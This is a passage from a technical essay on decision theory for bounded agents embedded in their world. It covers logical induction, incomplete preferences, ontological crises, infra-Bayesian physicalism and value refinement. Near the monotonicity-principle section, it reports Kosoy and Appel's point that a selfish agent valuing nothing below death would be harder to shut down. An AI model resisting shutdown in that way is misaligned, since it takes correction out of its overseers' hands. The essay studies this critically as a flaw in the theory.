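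Demski proposes letting an agent update her expectations in any way she likes, as long as others cannot too easily exploit them through bets. This condition replaces Bolker's axioms, and her expectations may violate the averaging axiom at any given moment. The agent then values a quantity defined by sentences. She may be uncertain about its size for logical as well as empirical reasons, and no part of her has to compute it from a complete world.

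### Procrastinating forever

If waiting brings no benefit, an agent of this kind presses the button as soon as she has any doubt that she would press it later. But Demski admits that she might procrastinate forever if waiting does bring a benefit.

Suppose pressing the button is worth 5 now and will be worth 10 once a certain program has halted, while never pressing it is still worth −10. The program never halts, but the agent cannot prove this. She is 90 per cent sure that it will halt, and she would press the button as soon as it did. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so she waits. If her confidence never falls below 75 per cent, she will wait every day and end up with −10.

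Logical induction does not guarantee that an agent's beliefs about whether programs halt converge to the truth, so she may keep expecting a program to halt when it never will. Demski compares her belief to a belief in nonstandard numbers. The usual axioms of arithmetic do not rule out numbers greater than every ordinary whole number, so they also do not rule out that the program "halts" after such a number of steps. Her false belief is therefore consistent with the axioms.

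Demski thinks such an agent has examined its own decision-making as well as it can, and that this kind of reasoning is bound to be fallible. But the people who built such an agent might strongly object to what it did, so he also considers the case a problem for AI alignment. He leaves open what feedback would correct it.

Watching the agent for any number of days would not reveal her mistake either, because each day's wait looks reasonable given her beliefs. To know she is mistaken, an observer would need a proof that the program never halts, which the agent lacks. So her mistake does not come simply from her being inside the world. Still, an agent can satisfy the theory and get the worst possible result, which is a serious weakness. Reductive utility avoids this by excluding her preferences. If her utility were continuous, waiting forever would be worth almost the same as waiting a very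 long time and then pressing the button.

### How much of the algebra a finite agent can hold

Logical induction assigns probabilities to sentences, whereas Bolker's theorem is about propositions in a complete atomless algebra. There are many more propositions than sentences. On the dial, for instance, "the pointer stops below x" is a different proposition for each position x, and by Cantor's proof no list can include every position. But we can list all the sentences of a written language, first by length and then alphabetically. Most of the propositions that Bolker's agent ranks therefore cannot be expressed in her language.

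The sentences of a formal language form a Boolean algebra if we count provably equivalent sentences as one proposition. For the usual axioms of arithmetic, this algebra is atomless. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that adding any sentence consistent with the axioms still leaves some other sentence undecided, so we can always divide a proposition according to whether that other sentence is true. But the algebra is not complete, so Bolker's theorem does not cover it.

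There is also no general method for finding out whether two sentences of arithmetic are equivalent, so an agent can understand two sentences without knowing that they express the same proposition. A theory that gives one probability to each proposition assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every logical truth and everything that follows from her beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, this follows from any statement, so she must be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out.

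It is a major idealisation to assume that an agent smaller than its world knows everything its beliefs imply. Demski and Garrabrant note that if we do not know what a belief implies, we cannot tell how much credit it deserves for its predictions. An agent might have the right theory of the weather but be unable to use it to predict tomorrow's, because the calculation would take a year.

### Worlds that seem possible

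Herrmann thinks philosophers have exaggerated the problem. He thinks it arises because they build the agent's propositions from worlds that are possible in fact, rather than from her "personally possible" worlds, which can differ on any digit she has not worked out. He finds basically the same idea in a 1967 paper by the philosopher Ian Hacking.

This removes the need to know all of mathematics, but the agent must still know a great deal of logic. Her propositions still form a Boolean algebra, so she must recognise when a combination of them is impossible. With 100 yes-or-no questions there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of answers, and every known method sometimes has to check a very large number of them. She could instead treat a long combination as a new proposition without any internal structure, but then the averaging rule would no longer connect its value with the values of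 its parts.

The proposal also barely restricts what she may believe before she has done a calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues make this criticism of methods, including Hacking's, that relax the laws of probability until someone has proved the relevant implication. Suppose an agent assigns each remote digit of π a 90 per cent probability of being a 7, and treats the digits as independent. Her probabilities over her personally possible worlds are coherent, and checking a thousand of the digits would not change her mind about the rest. Logical induction excludes her, because a simple trader could get rich at her expense.

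### Incomplete preferences

Bolker's axioms also require the agent to have an opinion about everything in her algebra. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) accepts Bayesian decision theory for someone who has formed a judgement on every relevant matter and thought through all the consequences, but he thinks people are rarely in that position. He aims to extend Jeffrey's theory to agents who have not considered every possibility and have no settled view about many of those they have considered.

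Bradley proposes that such an agent's preferences should be "coherently extendable", meaning that they can be added to until they form a complete and coherent ranking. Suppose the walker would rather have a red scarf than a blue one, and has never thought about the news that she will get one or the other. Bolker requires her to rank this news between the two scarves. Bradley's condition lets her leave it unranked, but she may not rank it above the red scarf, because no coherent ranking could include that.

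Incomplete beliefs can leave a choice open. Suppose the walker thinks the probability of rain is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. With the values in her original table, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth somewhere between 4 and 7, so her attitudes do not determine which act is better. Bradley compares two ways for an agent like her to proceed. She can make up her mind, for instance by settling on a probability of 0.45, which makes leaving the umbrella worth 5.5. Or she can adopt a different decision rule, such as a cautious one that picks the act with the highest worst-case value. She would then take the umbrella, because taking it is worth 5 and leaving it could be worth only 4.

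This describes a person much more believably than a complete ranking does, and it fits an agent's own point of view, because her model no longer has to contain opinions she does not have. But being coherently extendable is still a demanding condition, because once the propositions are complicated, working out whether even a few preferences have a coherent extension can be as hard as the logical problems she could not solve. Although a theorist can use the condition to judge her preferences, she may be unable to check them herself.

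### Learning which choices pay

Logical induction has the advantage that a program can satisfy it, but it is not a theory of choice. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* acknowledges this, and adds that the known program uses its resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to reach good beliefs. It is also unclear whether such a program has sensible beliefs about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true, and the agent in the five-and-ten problem needed such beliefs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

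*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies similar ideas to choices. An agent faces one decision after another. Each time, she chooses from a finite list of options, estimates the reward she will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. She also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those computable within a certain time. Each hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward.

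Under the theory, the agent must meet two conditions. In the long run, her estimates must not on average exceed the rewards she receives. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than she estimates, she must have a reason to reject it. She has one if she follows its recommendations again and again and the rewards fall short of its predictions by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that each time the agent can either take a sure 0.4 or bet on a binary digit far into the expansion of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. She cannot predict the digits, and about half of them are 1.

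| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward in tests | May she go on rejecting it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| Bet on the digit | 0.49 | 0.5 | No |
| Bet on the digit | 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes |

She cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis that promises 0.49, so her estimates must eventually be at least that high. The same is true of promises closer to 0.5. Because she must not overestimate, she then has to earn about 0.5 on average, which she can do only by betting on the digit nearly every time. If the sure payment were 0.6, the same reasoning would lead her to take it. She does not need logical omniscience, although she may choose badly at first.

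The theory can also deal with choices that refer to the agent. In one example, the first option pays 1/2 for certain, and the second pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent who always chose the best option would face a contradiction, because the second option would be better if she knew she would choose the first, and worse if she knew she would choose the second. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the first option and to expect 1/2. She gets nothing whenever she tests a hypothesis that recommends the second option.

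An agent like this would also stop taking the five if the five-and-ten problem kept recurring. A hypothesis that recommended the ten and predicted its full value would keep predicting a higher reward than she estimated, so she would have to test it, and each test would confirm the prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues do not define rewards for options she does not choose, so in this respect their theory assumes less than any theory that relies on what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

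But much of the Jeffrey–Bolker theory is missing. The agent estimates the reward of the option she chooses, but she has no desirability for rain or for any other proposition that isn't an option. Something outside her supplies the list of options and the rewards, as with Alexei's controller and screen. She also has to receive a reward after every decision, but in the button case no day of waiting settles whether she will get 10 or −10. And if the walker lends her umbrella to a stranger, she will never learn from a reward whether he got home dry.

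## What happens when the agent's concepts change

The walker can already ask whether the stranger got home dry. But an agent who lives in the world long enough also learns to ask new questions. She finds out that water consists of molecules, or that what she took for one disease is two. She then has to extend her existing beliefs and values to propositions she did not have before.

### New physics and old values

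Suppose an agent's utility function is defined over complete descriptions of the world as solid particles with definite positions, and it assigns more utility to worlds with more paperclips. Physicists then convince the agent that the world consists of quantum fields. The function is undefined for every world the agent now thinks possible, so the agent has no preferences until someone supplies a translation between the two kinds of description. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of basic things that a description of the world mentions.

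The obvious repair is a rule that translates each state of the fields into the old description. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel argue in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that such a rule causes a new problem. Once the agent's model contains a translation from physics into paperclips, it takes few words to state the hypothesis "if all the paperclips are red, a constant of nature doubles". An agent that favours simple hypotheses will therefore consider this one too probable. The hypothesis is extremely complicated in purely physical terms, because red paperclips are a complicated arrangement of fields.

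The Jeffrey–Bolker theory seems safer because the agent can keep the propositions she already values. The walker wanted to get home dry before she knew any physics, and "I get home dry" stays in her algebra when she learns about molecules. If physics lets her distinguish several ways of getting home dry, she can value each of them, and the averaging rule connects those values with the old one.

But everyday propositions can fail too. Suppose someone wants two lamps, one on Earth and one on Mars, to light at the same moment. According to relativity, whether they do depends on the observer's motion. She has to replace the old proposition rather than divide it into finer ones. She might replace it with "the lamps light at the same moment as judged from Earth", but the averaging rule does not determine how much she should want that. Everyday propositions survive more changes in physics than propositions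 about particle positions do, but they may not survive every change.

### What a full solution would need

Kosoy agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem, but she finds only a hint of a solution in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, she asks what language the agent builds its propositions in and how observations change their desirability. She also wants a proof of something about the resulting agent that could guide choice. She thinks Demski expects logical induction to supply all this but has not shown that it does.

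The complaint about observations is partly too harsh. If the agent learns E and nothing else, the natural rule is that the new desirability of A is the old desirability of A ∧ E. Leaving the umbrella was worth 4 to the walker before she learned that it was raining, and 0 afterward. This rule covers any E already in her algebra, but not the moment when someone first explains to her a possibility she had never considered, because no proposition in her algebra describes it.

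The complaint about language is fair. Bolker's theorem starts with an algebra of propositions and includes no account of where they come from. Logical induction also starts with a formal language that someone else has chosen.

### A rival that keeps the utility function

Kosoy and Appel's own theory keeps the utility function but changes what it depends on. They build on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in a podcast interview (AXRP episode 14, 2022) as a way to analyse learning when one cannot assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This is always the case for an agent smaller than its world.

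An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of the usual single one, and it does not regard any of them as more likely than another. It judges each policy by the expected result under the distribution that is worst for that policy. The walker who put the probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.6 and took her umbrella to be safe was reasoning this way. The method suits an agent with an incomplete theory of the world, since the set can cover every way the missing part might turn out.

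The "physicalism" in the name is a response to dualistic agents such as AIXI. The laws of physics do not single out any camera as the agent's eye, so a dualistic agent needs extra "bridge rules" that connect physical events with its observations and actions. Kosoy and Appel point out that such an agent may suspect that throwing a towel over its camera will change the laws of physics. "Every pixel is black" is very simple to describe in terms of the agent's inputs, so a hypothesis in which something strange follows from it is simple too. The agent also cannot treat its own existence as evidence for the theory of evolution, which explains that existence, because its model takes its existence for granted.

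In their theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the results of computations. Different hypotheses can describe the physical state differently, for example in terms of particles or fields. Utility depends on which computations the universe runs and what their results are, not on the physical description. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, the relevant computation is its own program, run on the observations it might have. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics in which it defines a diamond.

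### Which computations the world runs

The agent therefore needs a way to tell whether the universe is running a given computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later essay on the theory, illustrates the test with 7 × 9. If the history of the physical universe is compatible only with the answer 63, the universe has run the computation. If that history would have been the same whether the answer was 16 or 42, the universe has not run it, so nobody can have worked it out on a calculator or laid out 63 things in seven rows of nine.

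The physical evidence often settles the matter only partly. Suppose a program prints either 0 or 1, the agent has no idea which, and the result affects whether a lamp is on.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the program prints 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the program prints 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability common to both rows | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two rows have 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 in common, so with probability up to 0.3 the lamp could behave the same way whatever the program prints. Kosoy and Appel prove that in such a case the probability that the universe is not running the program can be as high as 0.3, but no higher. If the lamp were always on after a 0 and always off after a 1, the limit would be zero.

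The "bridge transform" turns beliefs about physics and computations into beliefs about which computations are running. The agent also applies it to its own program, and finds itself in the world by working out which inputs the world runs that program on. The agent doesn't need a fixed boundary between itself and everything else.

The agent cannot use a single probability distribution here, because the bridge transform would then imply, more or less, that the universe runs every program all the time. In a comment on the essay, Kosoy explains that an agent can meaningfully ask whether the universe runs a program only if it has "Knightian" uncertainty about the program's result, which is uncertainty it does not express as a probability. It must also have this kind of uncertainty about its own future behaviour, or its counterfactuals would make no sense.

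Both requirements bear on the dispute about agents inside the world. The requirement about behaviour puts Kosoy close to Spohn and Levi, who deny that a deliberating agent has probabilities for her options. The requirement about results is hard to reconcile with austerity, because an agent that wants to know whether the universe is computing 2 + 2 has to treat answers other than 4 as possible, even though it knows the sum.

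### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel chose this deliberately, because a closer look at the world might always reveal small features that depend on further computations. They want a more detailed physics to narrow down what the agent already thought possible without contradicting it.

Suppose an agent that uses worst-case reasoning gives an empty universe a utility of −3 and a universe with one suffering mind in it −8. The agent can never rule out that a universe that looks empty is running that mind somewhere out of sight, so the worst case for the empty universe is also −8. The agent's dislike of the suffering mind therefore makes no difference to what it does. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the utility function might as well obey the monotonicity principle from the start. Under this principle,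 running more computations never makes things worse.

Kosoy's example is an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Suppose seeing only the red room is worth −7 and seeing only the green one is worth −4. By the principle, seeing neither is worth at most −7, and having both experiences occur is worth at least −4. In the construction she and Appel suggest for selfish agents, the best-off copy of the agent determines the total, so both together are worth exactly −4, however bad the red room is for the copy that sees it.

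It follows that the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and that creating another, unconnected world can never make things worse overall, whatever happens in it. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death, and Kosoy and Appel note that this would make it harder to get the agent to shut down. Yet people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, and preferring nothing to such a world seems coherent. In a review written about a year after the essay, Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory and says that every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange.

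She and Appel list several responses. The one they find most plausible is that humans are not perfect physicalists, since our ancestors had no need to be. Another is that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, and may rank death above the worst outcome because it gives some weight to an afterlife. They also consider accepting the consequences, or concluding that the formalism contains a mistake.

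*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* takes up that last suggestion. It starts from the possibilities in which as few computations as possible are running, so the agent can conclude that a computation is not running, and its utility function no longer has to obey the principle. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar way to avoid the principle and warned that it would spoil the theory's compatibility with more detailed descriptions. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

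A simple case supports the warning about compatibility. Suppose the agent's physics describes only the outside of a sealed box, which looks the same whatever a certain program prints. In the non-monotonic version, the agent concludes that the universe is not running the program. It then adopts a more detailed physics, which includes a circuit in the box whose state matches the program's output, and concludes that the universe is running it. In the original version, the agent starts with both possibilities and then drops one. A theory meant for agents whose physics improves should behave like the original version, so removing monotonicity has a real drawback.

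### Where the outside viewpoint went

A reader asked Kosoy how the physical states in her theory help an agent identify the right ontology. She replied that they don't. Her solution is to assert that one ontology is correct, the one made up of the results of computations and the facts about which computations the world runs. The theory then provides ways to translate other descriptions into this ontology.

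The rival therefore moves the outside viewpoint from physics to computation. The agent can revise its theory of physics, but its list of programs stays fixed. Each possibility specifies the result of every program on the list, so it is a complete world with respect to those computations. Kosoy and Appel also fix finite sets of actions and observations in advance, as a dualistic theory does, although their agent has to work out where it is in the physical world.

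One can defend the move on the grounds that programs are a far more stable language than physics. The product of 7 and 9 is still 63 whatever the agent learns about quarks, and any general-purpose programming language can express any computation that another can. An agent that computes also already has some access to this language from within.

The agent must also express its values in terms of programs, which is difficult. The walker can want the stranger to get home dry without being able to write a program that defines "dry". Demski objected that reductive utility needs a beauty detector for arrangements of quarks, and here the agent needs one for computations. If an agent defined diamonds in a physics that turns out to be only roughly right, it also has to ask whether the world runs a simulation of that physics at all.

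### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Other work keeps Jeffrey's propositions and studies how an agent should add to them. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025), the published version of Bradley's book describes growing awareness with two operations. *Refinement* divides a proposition the agent already has, and *expansion* adds a possibility outside everything she had considered.

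| | At first | After refinement | After expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 | 0.4 (drizzle 0.3, downpour 0.1) | 0.36 |
| Dry weather | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Snow | not considered | not considered | 0.1 |

In both cases, Bradley requires the agent to keep the ratios between her old probabilities. The ratio of rain to dry weather is two to three throughout the table. This rule is called "reverse Bayesianism". If the walker later ruled out snow, she would divide her probabilities for rain and dry weather by the remaining 0.9 and return to 0.4 and 0.6, so becoming aware of snow is like ordinary learning in reverse.

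In 2021 Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson proposed two further principles, which London and Mohseni also summarise. *Awareness reflection* requires an agent's present probability for a proposition to equal the probability she expects to have, on average, after any growth in awareness she anticipates. *Preference awareness reflection* requires her not to expect that growth to change how she ranks things.

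Together, awareness reflection and reverse Bayesianism can require an agent who thinks she may discover a new possibility to lower her probabilities for the ones she already knows. Suppose the walker thinks there is an even chance that she will soon learn of a kind of weather she has never considered, and that she would then give it a probability of 0.1. Her probability for rain would fall from 0.4 to 0.36 if she learned of it and stay at 0.4 if she did not, so she expects it to be 0.38. Awareness reflection requires her to lower it to 0.38 now, and to lower her probability for dry weather from 0.6 to 0.57, which leaves 0.05 over.

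She can give the 0.05 to the proposition "the weather will be of a kind I have not thought of". Once this proposition is in her algebra, hearing about snow only refines it. An agent who anticipates new possibilities can therefore treat expansion as refinement, because richness allows a proposition about the limits of her own thinking. She cannot do this for a discovery that takes her completely by surprise. When ⊤ already covers everything she thinks possible, such a discovery has nothing to refine, so she needs a new algebra.

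### Refining one's values before acting

London and Mohseni apply refinement to values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each thinks that whatever one gains the other must lose. After some thought they notice that the orange can be divided in different ways. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both do well if each takes the part they want.

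In the formal version, an agent divides an act A into A ∧ B₁ and A ∧ B₂, using propositions she had not considered before. She does not know in advance how she will value the parts. If U₀ is her desirability now and U₁ her desirability after reflecting, London and Mohseni require that

U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)],

where E is the average over what she might discover. She may expect to change her mind about A, but not in any particular direction. They are less strict than Bradley about probabilities. The probability of the act may also change, as long as she cannot predict which way, so the old ratios need not survive.

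Their main theorem is that if A is the agent's best act now and the conditions below hold, the best act available after refinement has a higher expected value than A has now. Suppose a Sunday walk is worth 10 to the walker. She then realises that she could go by the river or over the hill, and that one route would be worth 14 and the other 6. Until she thinks about it, the two routes are equally likely to be the better one. If she just set out, she would be equally likely to take either.

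| What reflection shows | River | Hill | The walk as a whole | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the river | 14 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| She prefers the hill | 6 | 14 | 10 | 14 |

The walk as a whole is worth 10 in both rows, so the reflection principle holds. But she can now choose the better route instead of accepting the average, and this raises the expected value from 10 to 14. The proof generalises this example using the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers exceeds any average that gives weight to both.

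Reflection is worth up to 4 to her, so she should skip it if it costs more. London and Mohseni assume that the expected gains from repeated refinements shrink towards zero, and show that she should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the cost. With gains of 4, 2 and 1 and a cost of 1.5 per refinement, she would refine twice, for a net gain of 3.

They also define a quantity that multiplies an act's desirability by its probability, which Bolker calls v. The theorem would be false if agents ranked acts by v. Suppose the probability of the Sunday walk is 0.5. The walk would score 0.5 × 10 = 5, while the better route would score 0.25 × 14 = 3.5, so dividing an act would make her best option look worse. The theorem and its proof use U to rank acts, as Jeffrey's theory does, so the result holds.

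### What the theorem assumes

Some of the conditions are modest. The two parts must have a chance of differing in value, each must have positive probability, and in the basic version reflection must be free.

The assumption that the agent can choose each part is much stronger. Taking the umbrella in the rain was worth 3 to the walker on a windy day and 7 on a calm one. This is a good refinement, but she can't choose a calm day, so noticing the difference does not get her 7. London and Mohseni make this assumption by putting both parts on the agent's new list of acts. An atomless algebra guarantees that every act divides further, but not that the agent can choose any of the parts, so the theorem has the same problem as the hand-picked list of options.

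The argument also relies heavily on the reflection principle. The theorem measures the gain by the values the agent will have afterwards, which counts as a gain by her present values only if she trusts the process that changes them. Someone who expects a skilled salesman to talk her into valuing a watch at 14 has no reason to raise her estimate now, just as the guest who expects to drink four glasses of wine should not adopt her later confidence about driving. London and Mohseni say their results concern commitments that the agent already endorses and comes to specify more precisely. They set aside experiences that transform a person.

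They also extend the idea to conflicts between values. Suppose someone cannot weigh honesty against kindness, and telling the truth is more honest while staying silent is kinder. Dividing "tell the truth" into a blunt version and a gentle one may reveal that the gentle version is both more honest and kinder than silence. The theorem about such dilemmas shows only that this happens with positive probability, and one of its conditions is that the agent already gives positive probability to a range of cases where it happens. The theorem therefore adds little to the example.

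In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. If one player divides an act and both turn out to prefer the same version, both can gain, as with the orange. London and Mohseni state this result for payoffs that need not remain exactly opposed, so it does not cover chess or poker, where they do. Their proof also assumes, though the stated result does not, that changes in the two players' payoffs do not tend to go in opposite directions.

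The bargaining result uses John Nash's rule, which picks the agreement with the highest product of the two sides' gains. If the two sides want completely different parts of a thing, each can go from getting half of what they want to getting all of it. The proof relies on the claim that a wider choice of agreements never lowers anyone's payoff under this rule. That claim is false in general, so the theorem needs a different argument. Suppose the arborist and the baker can have payoffs of 0 and 1, 0.75 each, 1 and 0, or any mixture of these. Nash's rule gives them 0.75 each. If payoffs of 1 and 0.7 also become possible, the rule selects those, and the baker's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

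None of this depends much on Jeffrey and Bolker's framework. London and Mohseni find it convenient because every finer description of an act is already a proposition in it, but they conjecture that similar results hold in Savage's theory and others.

### The algebra in the background

London and Mohseni start with a complete atomless algebra that contains every conceivable proposition, and a preference ranking of all of them. The agent's view of her problem is a small part of this algebra, and she refines it by bringing in propositions from the rest. Before she reflects, she has never considered the river route, yet the model already includes it and ranks it against every other proposition, so it is unclear whose propositions these are.

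Taken literally, the larger algebra represents a viewpoint outside the agent's, and it violates austerity because it contains possibilities that have never occurred to her. If her refined values were already in the background ranking, reflection would only uncover them, and she would have no way to check that they were hers.

However, the proof needs only the agent's present beliefs about how the parts of her act might turn out, such as "one way of taking this walk will seem better to me than the other once I think about it". She can believe this proposition about herself before she knows what the two ways are. A modeller can therefore drop the universal algebra and keep two smaller ones, the algebra the agent has now and the one she will have after reflecting.

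The smaller model still requires the agent's old propositions to remain in her new algebra, because U₁(A) makes sense only if A belongs to both algebras. Propositions about the two routes meet this requirement, as do propositions about snow if the walker has left room for weather she had not thought of. The requirement fails for "the lamps on Earth and Mars light at the same moment." After learning relativity, the agent has no desirability for that proposition to compare with her earlier one, so the reflection principle does not constrain what she should now want.
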